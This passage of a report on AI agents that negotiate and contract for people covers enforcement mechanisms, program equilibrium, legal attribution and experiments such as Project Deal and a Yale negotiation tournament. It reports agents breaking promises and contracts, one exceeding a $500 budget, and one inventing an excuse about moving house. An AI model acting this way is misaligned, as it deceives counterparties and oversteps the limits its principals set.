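Tewolde and colleagues proved that, in theory, every mechanism except the short histories can support full cooperation, and they have a slightly weaker result for the short histories. Mechanisms that rely on future rounds also need another round to be likely enough. The low scores for reputation therefore reflect how these models used the information. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so an agent with a bad record would have benefited from changing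 its name.

The obvious fix is to attach an agent's record to its principal, since a power company can't change its identity as easily as its software. This requires a reliable way to link agents to their principals, and it works only if the principal expects to be in business long enough to care about its record.

### Contracts that a program enforces

Wyse and colleagues tested enforcement in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, published in July 2026. Their game, CT-Bench, has two players, Red and Blue, who cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the green corners. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

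On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help. Each of six models played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish.

In the main version of the game, players promise to spend chips on each other's later steps. Blue might spend chips on Red's step now in return for Red's promise to do the same for one of Blue's later steps. When Blue reaches that square, Red can refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to honour 1% of such promises and Qwen-3-30B failed to honour 94%, with an average of 32% across the six models. Some promises failed because a player had run out of the right chips.

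The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- A *coded trading contract* lists particular squares and who pays for each. A program transfers the chips automatically, and a player who can't pay scores zero.
- A *natural-language trading contract* is simply the negotiation itself. Another language model, acting as judge, rereads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
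- A *coded points contract* commits a player to hand over up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

Without a contract, the players together earned 0.77 of the maximum. Coded trading contracts raised this to 0.89, while points contracts (0.78) and natural-language contracts (0.75) made little difference. On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded trading contract and 46% with a natural-language one.

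With coded contracts, players made 38% fewer informal promises because the program already guaranteed some of the steps they needed. They still broke 29% of the promises they made, so they were not much more honest.

The poor result for natural-language contracts is more surprising, since they were enforced too. Mistakes by the judge don't seem to explain it. Wyse and colleagues found three errors among 1,155 moves that the judge approved. That check could not detect moves the judge wrongly rejected, but the players negotiated coverage for about the same number of squares under both kinds of trading contract, roughly 2.6 per game. They needed four, so they still had to trade during the game.

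Models proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game and accepted 0.7 under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under coded contracts. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as a reason in 94% of cases with natural-language contracts and 74% with coded ones. The researchers conclude that the models relied too heavily on the agreement they had. This is probably because a missing square is easy to spot in a list, while a long, friendly conversation can leave the impression that everything is settled.

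On the unequal boards, Blue, the weaker player, scored 68% higher on average with a coded trading contract than without one, while Red's average score did not change significantly. Red had the better outside option and could have demanded more in return for its help, but 49% of these contracts had each side cover the same number of squares. Points contracts were much more lopsided, and on 39% of the unequal boards only one player was promised anything. Red may have found it easier to use its advantage to negotiate over points than to work out the value of a different route. As Red, GPT-4.1 negotiated a net 12.9 points when it could see Blue's position, compared with 5.1 when it could not.

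Enforcement mattered most when the partner was unreliable. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other, it averaged 0 points without a contract and 54 with a coded trading contract.

Five of the six models played each board only once per contract type. GPT-4.1 played each five times, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, although its results with natural-language contracts shifted more than the others. All six models are well behind today's best, which may be better at noticing that a contract is incomplete. The advantage of automatic enforcement over a bare promise is more likely to last than the exact gap between code and natural-language contracts.

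Most business contracts are hard to turn into code. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) had agents negotiate a catering supply contract in natural language and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices changed and food spoiled or went missing in delivery. Nobody enforced the agreement. Agents broke it in 16% to 90% of episodes, including when it was easy to keep and when their partners were cooperating. Telling agents in the prompt not to break it, or describing institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also reduced their profits.

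The agents also struggled to write good contracts when the future was uncertain. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides. Agents seldom added clauses to cover problems such as a missing delivery unless the prompt suggested it. Enforcement can't fix a poorly written contract, and strictly enforcing one that has become impossible to fulfil may make things worse.

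### Making betrayal unprofitable

Before language models, researchers studied contracts among agents that learn by trial and error. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let such agents agree to payments that depend on what each of them does (*Get It in Writing*, 2022; journal version led by Haupt, 2024). Any agent can still act selfishly, but the payments remove its incentive to do so.

A simple example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2.

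Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator loses 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the defector loses 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. A player now loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting if the other defects, because two fines cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases, and both players prefer signing the contract to losing 2 each without it.

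Christoffersen and colleagues proved that self-interested agents who reason correctly will always reach the highest possible total payoff if one agent proposes the contract, any other agent can veto it, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. The proof assumes that every agent can observe the state of the world and that the payments are certain to go through.

The proposer can keep the entire gain. In the example, it could demand a signing fee of 1, leaving the other player with a loss of 2, the same as without a contract. Letting several agents make proposals seems fairer, but the researchers showed that the guarantee can then fail, because an agent may manoeuvre to improve its position before someone else's offer. Limiting the size of payments can also make the result fairer, though it may reduce the total.

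The approach also worked in simulations of harder settings. In one simulation, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning the river earns no reward. Agents trained separately left it dirty. With contracts, apple eaters paid others for each piece of waste removed, and total rewards were much higher. In another simulation, an ambulance paid the cars ahead of it to let it through. The researchers chose the form of each contract by hand, and the agents settled only the amount. The agents in CT-Bench had to work out more of the terms themselves.

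### Programs that read each other

Software agents can also reveal their commitments in a way people cannot, because one program can read another's code before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this allows cooperation in a single encounter, with no court, payment or future dealings.

Suppose two programmers each decide whether to share disk space. If both share, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and programs that simply choose an action should both refuse to share. But each programmer can instead submit this program:

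*If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, don't.*

If both agents submit a program that shares only with an exact copy of itself, both share and get 2. If one submits anything else, the other's program won't share, so the agent that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. Such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Those outcomes can be very unequal, so readable code can make a deal binding but doesn't determine how to divide the gain.

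Several researchers had described the same program earlier, the first in 1984. Its weakness is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a harmless comment to one copy makes the other defect. Agents that two companies wrote independently would almost never cooperate.

One fix is to have each program search for a mathematical proof about the other instead of comparing their texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach, and a later version works with limited computing time. In that version, a program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though the reasoning seems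 circular.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it exists, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement will be true. The proof system can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

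Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalized this theory in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Intuition is a poor guide to which rules produce cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found rules that look bound to produce conflict but lead to cooperation, and others that do the reverse. They were considering both software and companies that read each other's bylaws.

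*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler repair. With a small probability, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. Without the small probability, two such programs could simulate each other forever. If it is 5%, they go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before one simply cooperates, and each level above then copies that choice. In the disk-space example, a program that always refuses to share would get 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) notes that these programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike, so a stray comment in the code no longer matters.

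Language models can already predict some of what a program will do by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance, which is a problem for Oesterheld's repair because it uses chance. An error rate of 12% is also too high for valuable deals, although the models tested are now old.

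A principal may not want to publish its agent's instructions, because they could reveal the lowest price it would accept. The other side also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Partial information can still help. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that had only a rough idea of which program they faced cooperated more as that idea became more precise. Firms might therefore publish a short program that controls one promise, such as the release of a payment, and keep the rest of the agent private.

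### Giving an agent instructions the other side can see

A principal can also commit itself by the way it instructs its agent. In the earlier example, Firm B could sell its block of electricity to the grid for $20, and Firm A could use the block to earn $100. If they split the $80 gain equally, the price is $60. But if B's owner instructs its agent to refuse anything below $90, lets A see the instruction and can't change it during the talks, A should accept a price of $90 because it still gains $10. B's gain then rises from $40 to $70.

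B's instruction helps B only if A believes it is fixed. If B's owner can step in when the talks stall, A should wait. An agent whose owner can't step in may therefore get a better price than a more flexible one.

A's owner can do the same by telling its agent never to pay more than $30. The table shows each firm's gain over its outside option.

| | A's agent is flexible | A's agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
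| **B's agent is flexible** | A 40, B 40 | A 70, B 10 |
| **B's agent is firm** | A 10, B 70 | A 0, B 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of Chicken. Each owner wants to be firm if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is firm. If each must choose without knowing the other's choice, then in the symmetric equilibrium each is firm with a probability of 75%. They then fail to trade 56% of the time, and each gains $17.50 on average instead of $40. Commitment helps the owner who commits first, but it can prevent a trade if both try it.

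Conditional commitments avoid the clash. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of an ordinary legal contract, which each party commits to honour if the other does. It also gives an example that is bad for buyers, in which sellers promise to match any competitor's price. Undercutting then no longer wins customers, so all the sellers can charge what a monopolist would.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the losses even when the owners can't agree on who should give way. Suppose a clash between two firm agents costs each side $20, because B's electricity expires before it can go to the grid and A pays a penalty for late work. The owners could tell their agents to break off in time to avoid these losses. But if a clash no longer carries these losses, the agents may be firm more often, which could leave one owner worse off than before.

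So the owners also tell their agents to treat breaking off early as if it still cost $20. The agents then face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs, and should bargain exactly as before. Each owner saves $20 if the agents would have clashed, and nothing changes if they would have reached a deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves no party worse off, however the original game would have turned out, and leaves at least one better off in some cases.

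Agents can recognize a safe improvement without predicting the outcome, because they compare each possible outcome of the old game with the matching outcome of the new one. By contrast, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who decides whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, which theory alone can't settle.

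It depends on agents playing two games the same way when the games differ only in their labels, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. Language models may not satisfy it. In CT-Bench, the form of a contract affected how much the models went on trading, even when the contracts covered about the same number of squares. Owners could also undo the benefit by sending tougher agents once they know that clashes do little harm.

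*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs with a built-in renegotiation step. Each program first computes what it would normally do. If the two choices would clash and both programs include the same renegotiation step, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. This rescues a failed deal, whereas the customer in the hold-up problem renegotiated to take back what the supplier had been promised.

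### When a deal binds the principal in law

All these mechanisms act on the agents, but a court has to decide whether the people behind the agents owe anything. In the United States, much of the answer comes from laws decades older than today's agents. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (Baker McKenzie, *United States legal accountability for AI agents*, 2026). The Act's definition of an electronic agent seems broad enough to include modern AI, but courts still have room to decide when an action is attributable.

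Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the resulting terms", as quoted in the legal presentation *Delegating to Machines*. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, and it may be unclear whether a shop that accepts online orders has agreed to deal with AI agents.

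Courts can apply these rules without deciding whether software has intentions or is a legal person, as Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out. Cases are harder when the agent did something its principal did not want. Suppose B's owner privately told B not to sell for less than $40, and B sold to A for $25. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal may still be bound when a human agent exceeds its instructions, if the other side reasonably believed that the agent had authority. A could argue that the offer came through B's verified account and that A could not have known about the limit. How far courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents remains open.

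Under UETA, a user can reverse a mistaken transaction if the electronic agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies this rule to agents that overstep their instructions, such as one that commits its user to paying for 100 self-heating mugs of matcha tea. But the rule protects individuals who make errors, so a company whose agent simply agreed to a bad price should not count on it.

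Courts outside the United States have so far treated such software as a tool of whoever uses it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a case in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer, and the tribunal said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also describes a Singapore case in which the court rejected the trading platform Quoine's argument that a program's knowledge should be attributed to the person using it. The law firm suggests that courts could instead apply the law of agency to more autonomous systems. They would then ask what the AI agent was authorised to do, and would not need to find that the principal intended each deal.

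Authority from the principal may still not be enough. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* reports that the court held that a user's permission does not override a merchant's explicit ban, and that the agent may have violated federal hacking law. For now, the injunction helps platforms that want to keep outside agents away, though it is not a final judgment.

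The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private system for settling disputes, argued in a 2026 paper that existing contract and agency law is a poor fit for autonomous agents. Vaughn reports in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* that the association warned courts will impose their own rules if the industry doesn't build suitable legal arrangements. Legal fees are a further problem for small deals. If B's agent fails to deliver a $50 block of electricity, A may have a valid claim, but a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. For deals of that size, a program that holds A's payment until the power arrives will usually protect A better than the right to sue.

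## How well do AI agents trade for the people they represent?

Enforcing a deal doesn't help a principal whose agent agreed to a bad one. In the electricity example, Firm B can sell its block to the grid for $20, and the block is worth $100 to Firm A. B's agent can cost B money by not knowing what B wants. If B will need the power itself next week, selling may be a mistake even at a good price. The agent can also bargain badly and settle for $25 when A would have paid $60. Or the market may be poorly designed, so that A's offer never reaches B's agent and the agent sells the power to the grid.

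Each kind of loss has its own remedy. An agent that doesn't know enough about its principal needs more information, an agent that bargains badly needs a better model or better training, and a badly designed market needs different rules.

### A week of trading in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran for its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each got a $100 budget. Claude, the company's model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without human approval. In the 1996 experiment at MIT, by contrast, users kept stepping in to adjust their agents.

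Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People would hand over goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus copies, and they didn't find out which copy counted until they had filled in a survey. Agents in that copy made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

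Anthropic analysed all 782 sales across the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus had asked for $60 and let several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku had asked for $40 and lowered its price.

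Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Their items were 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference was just short of statistical significance. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate haggling skill if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities, though a principal would benefit from either skill.

If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's advantage raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. So people got better prices by having a better agent than the other side. When everyone upgrades, everyone pays for a stronger model and prices stay about the same, though people may still gain from the extra deals.

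### Why the losers did not complain

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked what they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

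These results are weaker evidence of contentment than they look. The scale had unfairness at both ends, so an average of 4 could mean that every deal seemed fair or that opposite complaints cancelled out. With only 28 people, a moderate preference for Opus could also have gone undetected in the ranking. And few people would notice paying $2.45 too much for a used item with no list price.

Still, nothing in the survey suggests that Haiku users knew they were doing worse, and they probably had no way to know. They would have needed to see what another agent could have got for the same item. The researchers could make that comparison across the four parallel markets, but customers in an ordinary market can't. People who can't tell that their agent is weak have no reason to replace it, so competition between agent suppliers may do little to close the gap.

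### Do instructions help?

One volunteer told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. The effect was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices. Aggressive instructions also did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price buyers paid.

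The agents followed instructions about style, but a different style didn't reliably get better prices. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent played the part, wiping away tears while haggling over the folding bike. Nobody assigned the instructions at random, so the people who chose to be aggressive may have differed in other ways.

Carefully written instructions may have more effect. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. The entrants were trying to win and could revise their prompts, whereas the office volunteers only answered a few questions in an interview. So a tuned prompt can probably help, but an ordinary user will probably gain little by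 asking for a hard bargain.

### What five minutes of conversation leaves out

In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard of the exact model he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but was missing the fact that he already had one, and better haggling would not have made the purchase useful.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured this kind of loss more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to one another, haggled and made deals. Each participant also ranked ten books by interest, so the researchers could compare the agent's estimate of its principal's preferences with the principal's own ranking.

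The agent and its principal agreed 61% of the time on which of two books was better. The ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got about 18 pairs wrong.

Once trading began, the agents traded well given what they knew about their principals. The market fell short of its potential mostly because of what they didn't know. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get 3 points of enjoyment from the book they brought and 8 from the other's, so a swap would raise their total from 6 to 16. If Ana's agent wrongly believes she prefers her own book, it will refuse every offer, and Ana and Ben will lose the 10-point gain even though neither agent bargained badly. If her agent wrongly believes she wants a third book, being better at bargaining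 only makes it more likely to get her that book.

The researchers then reran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is compatible with the finding about missing information, because a better model can get more from a given trade but still pursue the wrong trade if it misunderstands its principal.

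The balance would probably be different for other goods. Choosing a book is a matter of taste, and price hardly matters. Firm B's agent has much less to learn about its principal than an agent trading books does. For a flat, a job or a holiday, the amount an agent has to learn should be closer to what it is for books, and a mistake is far more serious. Even the principals' rankings in Project Swap were only predictions, because people can be wrong about whether they will enjoy a book.

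An agent can learn more about its principal by interviewing them for longer, by reading past purchases, or by checking before it closes a large deal. But questions and approvals take up the time that delegation was meant to save. An agent that has read its principal's messages can also reveal more, such as how urgently the principal needs a sale.

### How o3 won 15,000 negotiations

In December 2026 Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement, relayed in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026), did not name the models or the winner. Its description matches *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Tsinghua University. The winner in that study was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in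 2025.

Each of the five models bargained against every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. All 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon. For 400 listings, the buyer's highest acceptable price was above the seller's lowest, so a deal could benefit both. For the other 200, no such deal existed. Neither side knew the other's limit. The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and they had up to ten rounds. Every agent got the same strategic advice, including a suggestion to open aggressively.

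The table shows the share of the possible gain that each model obtained in the 400 cases where a good deal existed. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down faster than any other seller, closing an average of 55% of the gap between its asking price and its lowest price each round. Suppose a seller's lowest price is $100. At these rates it would ask for $304, then $192, and then $141. A buyer willing to pay up to $200 could accept in the second round, but would pay less by holding out. This lets the seller find out how much each buyer will resist and charge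 accordingly. In this example, o3's average share against Gemini 2.5 Flash corresponds to a price of about $188, and its share against another copy of itself to about $168.

When o3 was the buyer, it did the opposite and conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but closed the fewest deals, 86% compared with 98% for o3. An agent that concedes readily can therefore get its principal both worse terms and fewer deals.

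Bergemann and colleagues observed these habits but did not vary them, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of o3's success came from its opening prices. They also tested only bargaining over a single price, and no humans took part. All five models are well behind today's best, so the ranking is out of date.

The researchers also trained two small open models from the Qwen3 family, which shows more directly what changes an agent's results. They first had the models imitate negotiations by a stronger model. Before this training, the larger Qwen3 model, acting as a seller against GPT-4.1, closed 97% of the possible deals and kept 39% of the gain in them. Afterward it got better prices but closed only 49% of the possible deals. Its share of the gain in those deals was at most 68% in any price range. Counting failed deals as zero, it therefore won at most about 34% of the possible gain,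 down from 38% before training.

The second stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each result. The models went back to closing deals but no longer got better prices. An agent's score for price was zero whether it walked away or accepted a price that lost its principal money, so it had no reason to prefer walking away. Where no good deal existed, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5% of cases, up from 0.25% before this stage. A company that rewards its agents for the number of deals they close could make the same mistake.

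Some agents break limits they have been told about. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a test in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. In the Yale tournament, every model's breach rate was under 1% when a good deal existed, but the prompts also required agents to check each price against the limit. It is safer to enforce a budget through the payment system, which can refuse a transaction even if the agent has been persuaded to make it.

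### Are agents better negotiators than people?

*PieArena* (2026) compared how well language-model agents and people at an elite business school negotiate, using 167 sessions by people and more than 25,000 by agents. It concludes that the leading agents perform at the level of MBA students. So an ordinary person selling a used bike may already do better by having an agent negotiate, at least when the agent knows what the seller wants.

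Players who bargain differently can earn similar amounts. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), by Qian and colleagues, compared 216 people, several language models and a set of statistical agents in the same bargaining games, each with more than two players. The statistical agents were Bayesian, meaning they updated their estimates of the game's unknowns as evidence came in. They earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned about the same, but the language models made more cautious offers.

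A principal might reasonably prefer either style. If B can offer its electricity again tomorrow, a run of rejections does little harm and the aggressive agent is the better choice. If the block expires at midnight, B should want an agent whose first offer is likely to succeed. B can't tell from average earnings in a game with many chances to trade which agent to use for a single sale.

### Losses from the market's own rules

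The rules of a market can produce a poor result even when no agent does anything wrong. In the Yale tournament, the seller always named the first price, and sellers took most of the gain in nearly every pairing. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller got 68% of the gain, and because both sides were equally skilled, that advantage came from the role. Its size depended on how the model played, since two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the gain almost evenly.

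Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services from competing businesses' agents. The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

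In a market where agents stop looking before the best offer arrives, businesses would spend money on faster replies instead of better service. Giving each customer a stronger negotiator wouldn't fix this, because the agent still wouldn't see the best offer. A platform could remove the reward for speed by collecting proposals for a set period and presenting them together in random order, though agents might then favour whichever came first on the list. In its report on Project Deal, Anthropic raises the related concern that businesses will learn to write for agents' attention as they now do for people's, and that this may not benefit customers.

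Rules meant to make trade fair can also prevent it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that follow the same fairness rule but have different information. Suppose A and B each tell their agents to keep at least half of the estimated gain, and both agents know that the grid would pay B $20 for the block. B's agent estimates that the block is worth $100 to A, a gain of $80, so it asks for at least $60. A's agent has seen A's order book and estimates $70, a gain of $50, so it offers at most $45. They don't trade, although they would have $50 to share even by the lower estimate.

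The two sides disagree about the value of the power, not about whether an agent is keeping to its rule, so proof that it is would not help. Xie shows that verification can rescue a trade only when it covers the point in dispute. Here, A could let B's agent check a summary of its orders. If A instead suspected B's agent of ignoring the half-share rule, A would need proof that the agent was following it.

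### Would unequal agents make people more unequal?

A weaker agent costs its principal money, but estimates of how much vary widely. Stanford HAI reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with agents as capable as the sellers'. In Project Deal, the disadvantage was about 12% of the average price. On $5,000 of negotiated purchases a year, a buyer would lose about $100 at the first rate and about $600 at the second. Most shop prices are fixed today, which limits these losses, but sellers may set fewer fixed prices once haggling costs them almost nothing.

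Whether this widens inequality depends on who has the weaker agents. Project Deal assigned them by lottery, but outside the experiment people will choose and pay for their agents, and large companies have a head start. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale (MIT Sloan, 2026). A small supplier may have to negotiate with such an agent using a free one or none at all.

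One result from the Yale tournament suggests that buyers with little to spend could get the worst deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a buyer, won 17% of the gain in the fifth of cases where the buyer's limit was lowest, compared with 30% where the limit was highest. o3's share hardly changed. A high limit leaves more room for mistakes than a low one. But the limits depended on the price of the item, not on anyone's income, so the link to poverty is only a possibility.

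However, agents that bargain well may become cheap. In that lowest group, the smaller Qwen3 model initially won 1.8% of the gain as a buyer against o3-mini, but won 31.5% after imitation training. A small model that anyone can download made up most of its disadvantage without becoming more capable in general. If suppliers build such training into free agents, differences in subscription price may matter less than differences in what agents know about their principals.

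Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, who estimated that prices set by machine learning for each customer raised profit by 19% over the best single price and lowered consumers' total benefit by 23%. Yet more than 60% of customers were offered a lower price. Since most buyers did better even though buyers as a group lost, the average loss doesn't show whether poorer people were among those who lost.

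Evidence from Anthropic's volunteers can't settle this question, because they worked for an AI company and traded small items with colleagues, using money they had been given. A more convincing trial would assign agents of different quality at random to a representative group of households, which would use them for real purchases over several months. Researchers would compare prices, missed deals, unwanted purchases and time saved across income levels. A similar trial could give small suppliers stronger or weaker agents for talks with large buyers, and compare their profit margins a year later. Sales records alone would not be enough, because richer people buy different things and choose better agents.

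Such a trial should include people who have no agent. A household with a weak agent may pay more than its neighbour and still do better than it would have without one. In that case, inequality grows even though everyone gains. If the weak agent leaves its user worse off than having no agent, the case for regulation is much stronger. How small losses per deal add up over many years is a separate question.

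### How hard should an agent press?

Even if better agents became available to everyone, each would still have to decide how far to press an advantage when the other side is confused, desperate or badly represented. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported in October that before sending its own agents into such negotiations, Anthropic was consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

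Lawyers are a natural model because they owe loyalty to one side but have limits on how they treat the other. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to a comment on the rule, statements about how much a client values something or what the client would settle for ordinarily don't count as such facts. By that standard, B's agent may call $90 a fair price when B would take $20, but it may not invent a rival bid or lie about whether the power is reliable.

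Current agents don't always meet even this standard. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog apologised for a late reply by falsely claiming it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The false claim was harmless there, but an agent that made up a bike's repair history would mislead the buyer, and its principal might be held responsible.

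Hard bargaining can do harm even when it is honest. In the 200 Yale cases where no price could benefit both sides, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its limit 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the seller and $80 to the buyer, and the agents agree on $70. The buyer gains $10 and the seller loses $30. Hard bargaining usually just moves money from one side to the other, but here it leaves the two sides $20 worse off in total than if they had made no deal. The buyer's agent may not know this, because it can't see the seller's limit. A more practical safeguard is software on the seller's side that blocks any sale below the limit.

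People also restrain themselves because the other side may get angry and leave. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester in which a shop discounted items that customers had recently bought at a higher price. Customers who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the shop's most valuable customers reacted most strongly. AI agents may not provide this check. In the hold-up experiment by Yao and colleagues, all the AI suppliers accepted low offers that an angry person might have refused. A buyer who wants an agent to punish a greedy seller may have to tell it to remember past prices and shop elsewhere.

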